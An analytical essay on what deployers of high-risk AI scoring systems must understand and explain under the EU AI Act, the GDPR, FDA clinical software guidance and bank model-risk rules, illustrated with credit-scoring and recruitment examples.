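**An accurate system can use a forbidden characteristic.** In July 2015 a Finnish company, Svea Ekonomi, refused credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. He had no record of payment defaults. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how an outside firm had scored him by his gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women because they default more often, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got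 the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000.

The difference between men and women was real, so using gender may well have made the scores more accurate. But according to the Finnish financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), the tribunal found that the law prohibits the use of gender in credit decisions without exception. A table of error rates would not have revealed this problem. FIN-FSA also reminded banks that they are responsible for the legality of their lending even when an outside agency supplies the score.

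A defender of Durán can answer that his theory concerns belief. The lender may have been justified in believing that the man belonged to a higher-risk group, but not in refusing him on that ground. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction in medicine, where a doctor may be justified in believing a cancer diagnosis but not yet in giving chemotherapy. This answer defends the theory, but not the claim that reliability is all a deployer needs. Article 13(1) requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and a lender cannot appropriately use an unlawful score.

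A list of the inputs would have been enough to show the lender that the model used gender, and the specifications for input data under Article 13(3)(b)(vi) should contain one. A list is not enough if the model reconstructs gender from permitted facts, such as a person's occupation. FIN-FSA also warns banks about indirect discrimination, and to find it a bank would have to compare scores and errors across groups. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that some credit institutions had never assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models comply with equality law.

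**An error in the input.** In the earlier example, the officer knows that the applicant's missed payment was another bank's mistake. A reliabilist could point out that the published error rates already allow for such mistakes on average, because the provider's test data probably contained them too, but the rates don't reflect what the officer knows about this applicant.

If the bank can correct the record and run the application again, the new score of 8% is as trustworthy as any other score from the system, and the officer still doesn't need to know the reason for it. If nobody can quickly establish whether the record is wrong, the officer can run the application with and without the correction. The dispute then decides the case if the lending limit is 15%, but makes no difference if the limit is 20%. However, Article 13(3) doesn't guarantee the bank a second run, or an explanation in its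 place.

According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high score from Compas, a commercial risk assessment tool. He found an error in one of the inputs, but the company treated the weights as proprietary, so he could not show what difference the error made. Banks should expect such errors too, because FIN-FSA's review found that not all lenders sufficiently verify the financial information applicants give them.

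A provider's error rates don't measure how accurate a system is for applicants unlike anyone in its tests. Suppose someone who moved to the country three months ago applies for a loan. She owes half a year's income and has just started a job. She has no reported missed payments because no lender here has dealt with her before. The published formula treats this as a clean record and gives her a 12% risk of default. If everyone in the provider's tests had at least two years of credit history, the error rates don't cover people like her.

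Reliabilists can handle this case better than the other two. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ties reliability to the kinds of cases in which people use a system for a given task. On that definition, nobody has shown that the system is reliable for newcomers, so the theory does not support believing her score. But to apply the theory, the officer must know where the tested range ends. Schnurr notes that a description of the tests and their data lets deployers judge the acceptable boundaries of use. The provider has to supply this description only "when appropriate".

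Showing the officer a reason for the score could help here too. If the screen showed that the absence of missed payments had lowered the score, the officer might realise that the system had treated missing information as good behaviour. The officer would still need data about newcomers to know how they repay.

The tested range can also shift over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to treat living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer. After the factory closes and the risk disappears, the algorithm keeps recommending unnecessary operations, which are hard to recognise as such afterwards. Wrong refusals in lending are similarly hard to detect. If the bank refuses everyone the system flags, it never finds out which of them would have repaid, so its own records cannot show a rise in false flags.

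### What an explanation can add to a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes treating an explanation as information and valuing it by how much it improves a specific decision. The value of any information is the expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it. For the bank, the decision is whether to lend, the unknown fact is whether the applicant will default, and the payoffs are the profit or loss.

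Their first result seems to support the claim that reasons are unnecessary. An ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it only rearranges information she has already used. By the same argument, she gains nothing from the prediction if she has all the inputs.

The second step shows how unusual this person is. She doesn't need the scoring system either, because she already knows how often every possible combination of income, debt and payment history goes with default. A loan officer doesn't know this. The result therefore shows that explanations are useful because they help people with limited knowledge use the information in front of them.

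Payoffs in money also leave out some of what a bank has to find out. If only repayment counts, discovering that a score depends on gender has no value. Guo and colleagues' method can account for this discovery if the decision is whether the system is fit for use, rather than whether to lend. One of their demonstrations applies the method to an unknown fact about the model itself, whether its training data included toxic comments.

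Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similarly practical view of medical AI. He argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it may undermine either of two purposes, which are ensuring that a model works beyond the cases it learned from and helping clinicians and machines make good joint decisions. The newly arrived applicant raises the first concern, and the wrongly recorded payment raises the second because the officer has to combine the system's calculation with information the system didn't have. Neither purpose covers discrimination, so a lender needs to consider more purposes than Grote's two.

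Experiments so far provide only weak evidence that explanations improve real decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effect of explanations on their accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. In the second, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised their accuracy by about ten points, while highlighting random words raised it by about seven, and the margins of error overlap. Because the random highlights improved decisions without containing any information about how the system worked, better decisions alone do not prove that people have understood an output.

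## Professional users as the measure of sufficient understanding

A law can hardly prescribe a fixed amount of understanding, because understanding has no unit of measurement and a surgeon needs to know different things about an output than a recruiter does. Regulators instead name a person and a task, and treat the information as sufficient if that person can do the task with it. The AI Act, the US rules on clinical software and bank supervisors' guidance on purchased models all work this way, but they choose different people and attach different consequences to failure.

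### The person and the tasks in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the person who needs to understand the system is the deployer. Article 13(2) requires instructions for use to be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", and Recital 72 adds that providers should take into account the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the deployers they target. Deployers need this understanding to meet their obligations, most of which are in Article 26, and Article 13(1) ties the degree of transparency to those obligations.

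A deployer is usually an organisation, which can understand an output only through its staff. Schnurr therefore takes the Act's references to interpreting outputs to mean that the people who act for the deployer must be able to understand those outputs. They need not be the same people for every duty. Suppose a provider sells a high-risk system that reads job applications and scores each applicant's suitability. To meet the duties in Article 26, different people at the employer have to know different things.

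| Duty of the employer | What someone there must know | Who is likely to need it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Which jobs and applicants the provider designed the system for, and which uses it rules out | The manager who decides where to use it |
| Assign competent people to oversee it | What skills and training the work requires | The same manager |
| Oversee it | What a score means, and when to disregard it | The recruiter |
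| Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative | What the system reads in an application, and which kinds of application it handles badly | Whoever uploads the applications |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | How many errors are normal, and what a malfunction looks like | The recruiter |
| Keep the logs | What the system records, and where | IT staff |
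| Tell workers and applicants about the system | What the employer uses it for | The personnel department |

Most of this is general knowledge about the system, and none of it requires knowing the model's formula. Only the recruiter who oversees the system has to understand individual scores, and that recruiter may sometimes need the reasons for them.

The duties are less specific about how detailed the information must be. Schnurr calls the resulting benchmark highly abstract until someone applies it to a specific use. He accepts that providers may summarise the information, partly to protect trade secrets, as long as deployers can still draw meaningful conclusions. A single error rate for all jobs would summarise too much if the system made twice as many errors with technical jobs.

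He also notes that the information should help deployers choose a system. But the Act requires the instructions to accompany the system, so an employer may first see them on delivery, after it has made its choice.

### Whose comprehension counts

A joinery firm and a large bank both buy the recruitment system. The joinery firm has 30 staff, and its office manager does the hiring alongside her other work. The bank hires 2,000 people a year and employs statisticians. The instructions for use give the system's AUC as 0.81, with no further explanation.

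The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. The bank's statisticians know this. The office manager may think that 81% of the system's recommendations are right. If she has 60 applicants, of whom 6 are suitable, the average number of unsuitable applicants who rank above a suitable one is:

$$(1 - 0.81) \times 54 \approx 10$$

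If she interviews only the top five, she could easily miss most of the suitable applicants. Whether the provider has broken Article 13 depends on what "comprehensible to deployers" means.

Requiring that every actual customer be able to understand the instructions would protect small customers best. However, the provider has to design the system and complete the conformity assessment before it knows who will buy the product. The same instructions would also be lawful for the bank and unlawful for the joinery firm, and a customer could put the provider in breach by giving the job to an untrained intern. This reading is also hard to reconcile with the recital's reference to *foreseeable* knowledge.

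It is more sensible to consider separately each group that a provider targets than to consider only its typical customer. A provider that markets its system to small firms and banks would then have to make the instructions comprehensible to both. A provider can find out what kinds of organisation buy its product and what they are likely to know. Under a typical-customer standard, it would have to explain the AUC if most of its customers were like the joinery firm, but not if 70% were large companies with analysts, even though it knew that the other 30% were small.

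Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The provider could therefore argue that it may write its instructions for customers who obey the law, and that the joinery firm is at fault for its office manager's mistake. Article 13(1) gives this argument some support because it refers to the section that contains Article 26.

The argument is circular. How much competence is "necessary" depends on how hard the system is to understand, which depends partly on the provider's instructions. A provider could write more obscure instructions, raising the competence its customers need, and then rely on that competence to justify the obscurity. On its own, this reading sets no minimum standard for how clear the provider's instructions must be.

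The second and third readings work better together. The provider may assume that its customers train the staff who use the system, but those staff must be people its target customers could realistically assign. At the joinery firm, that means an office manager with perhaps a day's training. She doesn't have to know what an AUC is if the provider explains in the instructions that, among 60 applicants, about ten unsuitable ones will typically rank above a suitable one. The bank can use that sentence too. If the provider believes that only a statistician can oversee the system safely, it should say so and stop selling to firms that don't have one. This is an interpretation, and a court could adopt a different one.

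The two customers also differ in what they can do, which clearer wording cannot change. The bank can compare the scores of thousands of new employees with their later performance. The joinery firm hires three people a year, too few for its records to reveal a rise in errors. To monitor the system at all, it needs a task it can manage, such as reading ten rejected applications in each round and reporting any that look wrongly rejected. The provider would have to devise that task and describe it in the instructions. If the provider built the system on another company's general-purpose model, it may itself lack some of the necessary information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* predicts that this gap will weaken the deployer's oversight.

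### Clinical software that a professional can review

In the US, a similar test decides whether some medical software needs to meet the rules for medical devices at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating patients as a device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that give recommendations to health professionals. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding. A program must meet four conditions:

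1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software for patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

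For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the developer name the intended user and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the results of clinical studies and the data, so that the professional can judge whether the data represent her patients. The output should also point out relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing inputs. This information must be sufficient for the *intended* user, so the developer can assume more knowledge in a program for cancer specialists than in one for general nurses.

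Two of the FDA's examples show what the test requires. Both programs search a database of clinical studies using a patient's diagnosis and demographic details, and return a ranked list of treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The FDA assumes in both cases that the professional has the time and training to assess the studies. Only the cancer program passes. It supplies the full study reports with a short summary of each study's strength, and shows which studies best match the patient, while the depression program does neither.

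A third program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the FDA again assumes a professional with enough time and training. The program still does not meet the FDA's standard, because it does not adequately disclose what information it takes from the patient's record, and the professional cannot tell whether the developer tested it on separate data, how the cases varied in breast density or ethnicity, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The FDA expects more on this last point than Article 13(3) of the AI Act, which does not require reasons for single outputs.

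The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, cannot meet the fourth condition however much the developer discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Article 13 does not mention time, but too little of it can prevent understanding outside medicine too. A recruiter who has four hours to check 400 scored applications has 36 seconds for each. The deployer's duty to give overseers "the necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to do the work.

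Failing the US test has milder legal consequences than failing Article 13. A program that fails the US test remains a device, and its developer can still sell it by complying with the device rules. A high-risk system that fails Article 13 does not meet the requirements for sale in the EU. However, misjudging what the professional can understand may do more harm in the US, because the professional's review is the reason the program is not regulated as a device. The AI Act's other product requirements apply even if deployers understand the system perfectly.

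The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 (with a minor correction on 29 January). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary on the device guidance, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write that the 2022 version seemed to demand disclosures that were "virtually impossible to meet". The new version keeps most of the listed disclosures but recommends only a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail suited to the intended user, and warns against information overload. They conclude that companies with complex or proprietary algorithms can now disclose less detail.

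The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the changes as clarifications rather than a fundamental deregulatory shift. For example, the FDA moved its objection to urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but the result is the same. Covington also points out that the FDA has not explained how AI-enabled products could meet the conditions. The guidance mentions AI techniques only as one example of an approach that a developer might summarise.

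The revision changes how the FDA treats risk scores. In 2022 the FDA held that a program giving a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against some of these programs if they meet the other conditions. One example predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The exception does not cover predictions for the next 24 hours. More scores will therefore reach doctors with the doctor's own review as the main safeguard. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that such programs may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

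### Bought-in models in banks

Bank supervisors expect banks to question their models as well as use them. The current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026, calls this "effective challenge". Objective experts analyse the model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. The person who oversees a system under the AI Act also needs competence and authority, but Article 26 doesn't require that person to be independent of the business that benefits from the system.

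The guidance acknowledges that banks may not receive the code, data or methodology of a bought-in model, but it still applies the same principles. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, performance and development data, and checking over time that it remains accurate and suitable. Banks can examine a model's design by studying the theory behind it, but for some models the agencies consider interpretability measures or comparisons with other models more practical.

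The bank's experts can make a comparison without access to the provider's secrets. For example, the bank could fit a simple formula to its own past loans and apply it to 1,000 applicants whom the bought-in system has already scored. The bank's lending limit might be a 20% risk of default, with both scores falling on the same side of it for 930 applicants. The experts can then concentrate on the other 70. They may find that the provider's system captures something the simple formula misses, or that it handles a particular group of applicants badly. Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence, since both models could make the same mistake.

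Supervisors disagree about what should happen when a bank still does not understand a model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, compares the guidelines of several countries. The United Arab Emirates' central bank is the strictest and considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that firms may have to validate such models using the best information available. The earlier US guidance, from 2011, let banks rely more on comparisons and on sensitivity analysis (changing an input and observing the effect on the output).

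The strict rule would be hard to satisfy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models. Financial firms are among the deployers best equipped to understand a model, so the joinery firm is unlikely to do better.

Their own proposal is a limited exception for high-performing models. Supervisors would set standards of explainability according to the audience and the risk of the use, and a bank would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. It could then use a model that falls somewhat short of those standards if the model performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones. In exchange, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and be ready to stop using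 it quickly. Under this proposal, understanding is one way to control a model, and other controls can partly replace it. Article 13(1) requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and makes no exception for accurate systems, so a provider cannot make the same exchange.

US supervisors have meanwhile relaxed their expectations. Their 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and they will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, but the agencies planned to request information from the public on that topic, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026).

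The change also removed a more specific rule. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2021 handbook from one of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which required determining whether a hard-to-evaluate model's explainability was appropriate to its use. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies rescinded the handbook's booklet on model risk, along with 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

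The guidance defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and that definition alone gives the bank's experts little reason to look for discrimination. Deployers under the AI Act must also watch for risks to fundamental rights, so the same person can understand a model well enough to manage its financial risk but not well enough to spot those other risks.

### Assuming an expert reader

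The main advantage of measuring understanding against a particular person and task is that the requirement adapts to the use. A single rule can cover a system that scores exams and one that assists a surgeon, and legislators do not have to amend it whenever engineers invent a new kind of model. This approach also directs attention to information that people can act on, unlike a list of the model's parameters.

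The main weakness is that the provider can influence who counts as the reader. It could write "for users with training in statistics" on the first page of the instructions, leave out the explanation of the AUC, and still sell the system to joinery firms.

A provider that advertises to small firms can foresee what those firms know, whatever reader the first page of its instructions assumes. Article 13(3)(b)(iii) of the AI Act also requires the instructions to describe risks that may arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This arguably includes use by untrained staff when the provider knows that many of its customers have no other staff. A market surveillance authority could compare the assumed reader with the provider's advertising and customer list.

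The FDA's examples suggest that expert readers need no less evidence than other readers. The developers of the mammogram and depression programs could assume that users were trained professionals, but the programs still failed because those professionals lacked the facts they needed to apply their training. Experts need fewer explanations of terms but can use more data. A provider writing for statisticians should therefore supply the test results they would want, and an AUC alone would not be enough even for the bank.

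This answer has been weaker since the 2026 revision. Developers can cite "appropriate for the intended user" and "avoids information overload" as reasons to leave something out, though both are sensible instructions for writing a clear document. The FDA tries to prevent this by recommending that developers put the most relevant information first and make further detail available. Whether that works depends on how much detail developers consider appropriate.

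Professionals who are assumed to be experts may also lack the relevant expertise. The FDA defines health professionals by their licence, registration or certification, and includes practical nurses, dentists and social workers as well as physicians. A medical licence is good evidence that someone can judge a treatment guideline, but much weaker evidence that they can tell whether a developer's test data were independent of the training data.

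Some of the professionals' own representatives seem to share this doubt. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. The groups have an interest in avoiding liability, and their argument concerns regulated devices, not exempt software. But if doctors cannot evaluate a device that the FDA oversees, they probably cannot evaluate similar exempt software either.

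A defender of the approach can reply that doctors only have to notice when a recommendation doesn't fit the patient, which their training prepares them to do, rather than evaluate the whole product. That is enough when the professional can compare the output with her own knowledge. For example, a doctor can reject a recommended drug if the patient is allergic to it, without knowing anything about the test data. But neither a doctor nor a loan officer can tell independently whether a risk score that combines many inputs should be 12% or 17%. They have to rely on evidence about the system, which someone with different training may have to assess first.

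A large bank can pass that work to its model experts. A small deployer usually can't, yet Article 26 has no size threshold, whereas the US banking guidance largely leaves small banks alone. Providers could reduce the problem by describing the reader they have in mind, including the skills and training needed and the time required to check each output. This description would fit in the account of human oversight measures that Article 13(3)(d) already requires in the instructions. The joinery firm could then see before its first recruitment round, and ideally before buying, that the provider was counting on someone the firm does not employ. The description would not prove that such a person understands the output, which would require trials with users.

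## What the affected person is owed, and what the deployer must know to give it

Suppose the bank lends only to people whose predicted risk of default is below 15%, so it refuses the applicant who scored 17%. Part of her score comes from a missed payment that another bank recorded by mistake. She doesn't know about the entry and asks why the bank turned her down.

EU rules on data protection, consumer credit and AI may each entitle the applicant to an answer. Under all of them, that answer would have to come from the bank, even though the provider built the model. code.europa.eu's *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that an organisation cannot disclose information it cannot access. What the bank must know about the score therefore depends partly on what it owes her.

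### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

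The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment to the woman, whom the judgment calls CK. The company objected that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found this inadequate. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged the city, a Vienna court noticed that the company's information seemed to be untrue, because it showed her to have very good credit standing, whereas the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

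An expert appointed by that court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The GDPR lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, and the court reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons. The ruling settled an old dispute, described in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024). Some scholars had found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, while others saw only a right to general information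 about the system, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital.

According to the CJEU, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant for CK, so it does not help that an expert could recalculate her score from the formula. But the company can't use complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation.

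The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simpler explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. With the published scoring formula from earlier, the bank could give its applicant several such explanations. Her score would have been 8% without the missed payment, just below 15% if her debts had been 43% of her annual income instead of 50%, and 14% if she had been with her employer for six years instead of four. The judgment does not settle which of these the bank should choose. For more complex models, such explanations can also mislead applicants about what to change.

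An answer of this kind must still accurately describe the actual assessment. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the result it had reported to CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

The CJEU held that a company that considers the requested information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore does not allow an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Disclosure to an authority or court works if the company holds the secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did. A bank that has bought a scoring system may not have the information, so the authority or court would have to get it from the provider.

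The right covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and at the bank a loan officer looks at the score before deciding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes an earlier credit case, SCHUFA (2023), in which the CJEU held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The applicant can probably rely on the same reasoning if the officer refuses almost everyone above the limit, but probably not if the officer seriously weighs other facts. A bank with better human oversight may therefore owe her less explanation under the GDPR.

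### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, on ai-act-law.eu, applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal effects on the affected person or affect her similarly significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

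The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure. It therefore does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. EU law, or national law that complies with it, may also create exceptions or restrictions, according to *Article 86*, a page on euaiact.com. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

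Górski concludes from this last rule that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive already gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The assessment need only involve automated processing, so the right applies even if the loan officer also takes part.

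He is probably right about most consumer loans, but not about all credit scoring. A self-employed carpenter who borrows to buy a van for her business is not acting as a consumer, so the directive does not protect her. If a loan officer genuinely decides her case, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply either, leaving her with Article 86. The words "to the extent" also suggest that Article 86 can fill gaps in an explanation given under another law.

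**When the right applies.** The 2026 amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but, as its text on EUR-Lex shows, left Article 86 unchanged, so on paper the article has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the transitional rule for older systems exempts both providers and deployers, and it covers every Annex III system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027. A claim about an Annex III system is therefore unlikely to succeed before that date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that the right's practical reach follows the timetable for high-risk systems. Even in 2029, someone scored by a bank using an unchanged older product may have no right under Article 86, though the GDPR has no such exemption.

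**What the explanation must contain.** The phrase "main elements of the decision" could be read as requiring very little. The bank might tell the carpenter that the system put her risk at 17%, that its limit is 15%, and that the officer found no reason to make an exception. The bank could give this accurate answer without knowing anything about the model, but she would not learn whether the 17% was justified.

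BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues for much more in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says the bank should disclose the specific data and how the system used them to reach the outcome. BEUC interprets Article 86 in light of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment because both concern a right to a "meaningful" explanation. It relies on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that the information people need depends on their other rights. For example, someone with a right to correct mistakes must be able to see them.

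This is a good argument for including the main reasons for a score that decided the case, but a weaker one for some of BEUC's other demands. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not come with a right to contest the decision, so BEUC links it to the right to complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC concludes that the explanation should help people identify any breach of the Act, including biased data or poor validation. But such faults often lie in the provider's development work, which the deployer has not seen, so it makes more sense for an authority to investigate them than to expect a loan officer to describe them.

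Before *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026), Kaminski and Malgieri had each written about explanation under the GDPR. According to Nannini's summary of that work, Malgieri and a co-author wanted individuals to receive both the system's general logic and an intelligible account of the decision about them, while Kaminski described layers of transparency, with meaningful information for individuals and deeper access for regulators and experts. The CJEU's solution for trade secrets resembles Kaminski's layers, because a court or authority may see material that the individual does not.

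Górski doubts that technical explanations help applicants. He wants banks to justify a refusal by giving the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them to the decision. He compares a bank that relies on a score to a judge who relies on an expert but must still justify the judgment in her own words. Applicants do need that justification, but it can't replace an account of the score. Dun & Bradstreet's statement to CK, for example, was easy to understand but apparently did not match what had happened.

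### Refusals under US credit law

US law is more specific about what the answer must contain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons, and stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The thin answer to the carpenter would therefore not meet the US requirements.

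In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, published circulars on complex algorithms. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the agency took the law to mean that lenders cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain it. The agency withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025. This removed a clear official statement of how the statutory duty applies to AI, and lenders may now find it easier to argue that vague reasons are enough. But the duty remains, and the withdrawal did not exempt complex models. In the EU, a similar principle about complexity comes from the CJEU's judgment, which an agency can't withdraw.

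US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, though some states require explanations for decisions outside credit. Colorado re-enacted its AI statute in May 2026, and the statute will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

The table shows how each rule applies to the applicant with the wrongly recorded payment. For Article 86, it assumes she is borrowing for her business.

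| Rule | What the bank would tell her | What it needs to know about the model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the refusal counts as automated | Which of her data the system used and how; for example, that the score would have been 8% without the missed payment | How her data affected the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, if she borrows as a consumer | How the automated assessment works and how it affected the refusal | At least how the system generally uses such data |
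| Article 86, thin reading | That the system scored her at 17%, above the 15% limit, and the officer made no exception | Nothing beyond the meaning of the score |
| Article 86, fuller reading | The same, and that the missed payment raised her score | The main reasons for her score |
| Regulation B, if she applied in the US | That the principal reasons were a reported missed payment and high debt relative to income | The factors that counted most against her |

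The thin answer would not show her the mistake. The US answer would, but she still wouldn't know that correcting the record would bring her below the limit. Only the statement about the 8% score would show her both the entry and how much it mattered.

She could also find the mistake by asking to see her data. The CJEU pointed out that the GDPR separately lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, so that they can check whether the data are correct. If the bank stores the missed payment, she can find it in her file and ask for a correction. But the file won't show whether that entry or her debt led to the refusal.

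The bank can give the fuller answers if it has the published formula, or if the provider lets it rerun the application with different data. If the system is the documented neural network and the bank can't rerun the application, it can't give those answers. The system might then comply with Article 13 and still leave the bank unable to meet its duty under the GDPR.

### Whether the provider must equip the bank to answer

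Article 13(1) bases the required transparency on the deployer's duties in Section 3, which does not include Article 86. Recital 72, however, describes transparency as a way to help deployers fulfil their obligations under the Act, without specifying a section.

On the narrow reading, Article 86 adds nothing to the provider's duties. The legislators referred to only one section of the Act in Article 13(1), when they could have referred to the whole Act. They also dropped Parliament's link between transparency and explanations for affected persons, and a recital cannot restore it. Besides, Article 86 concerns the bank's decision, and the provider doesn't know the bank's lending limit or what the officer considered. This last argument is only partly convincing, because the provider may be the only one who can explain the score the bank relied on.

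On the wide reading, providers must design their systems so that deployers can answer affected persons. Recital 72 supports this, and so does the purpose of Article 86, since the right is of little use if the deployer cannot obtain the answer. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU likewise interpreted a right to information by considering what people need it for. Another provision in Section 3, Article 26, requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses the system, and Recital 93 adds that it should inform them of their right to an explanation. It would be strange if the bank had to tell applicants about a right that the system prevents it from honouring.

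The text better supports the narrow reading. To adopt the wide reading, a court would have to ignore the words "Section 3" in a provision whose breach can lead to fines for providers. The link through Article 26 helps the wide reading, but it concerns telling applicants about the right, which the bank can do without understanding the score.

Often the choice will make no difference. If the officer can't oversee a score without the reasons for it, as with the disputed payment, the provider has to make them available anyway, and the bank can then give them to the applicant too. Günther and colleagues similarly suggest that a provider could supply their explanation cards under Article 13 and a deployer could use them to prepare its answer under Article 86. The choice matters when nobody disputes the data. The officer may then be able to oversee the score with error rates and a list of inputs,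 while the applicant still wants to know why it is 17%.

For consumer loans, even the wide reading may not help the bank. Recital 72 refers to obligations under the AI Act, but the bank's duty to explain its decisions on these loans comes mainly from the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. If those laws take precedence over Article 86, the bank has no Article 86 obligation that the provider would have to support. The bank would then depend on the oversight argument or on its contract with the provider.

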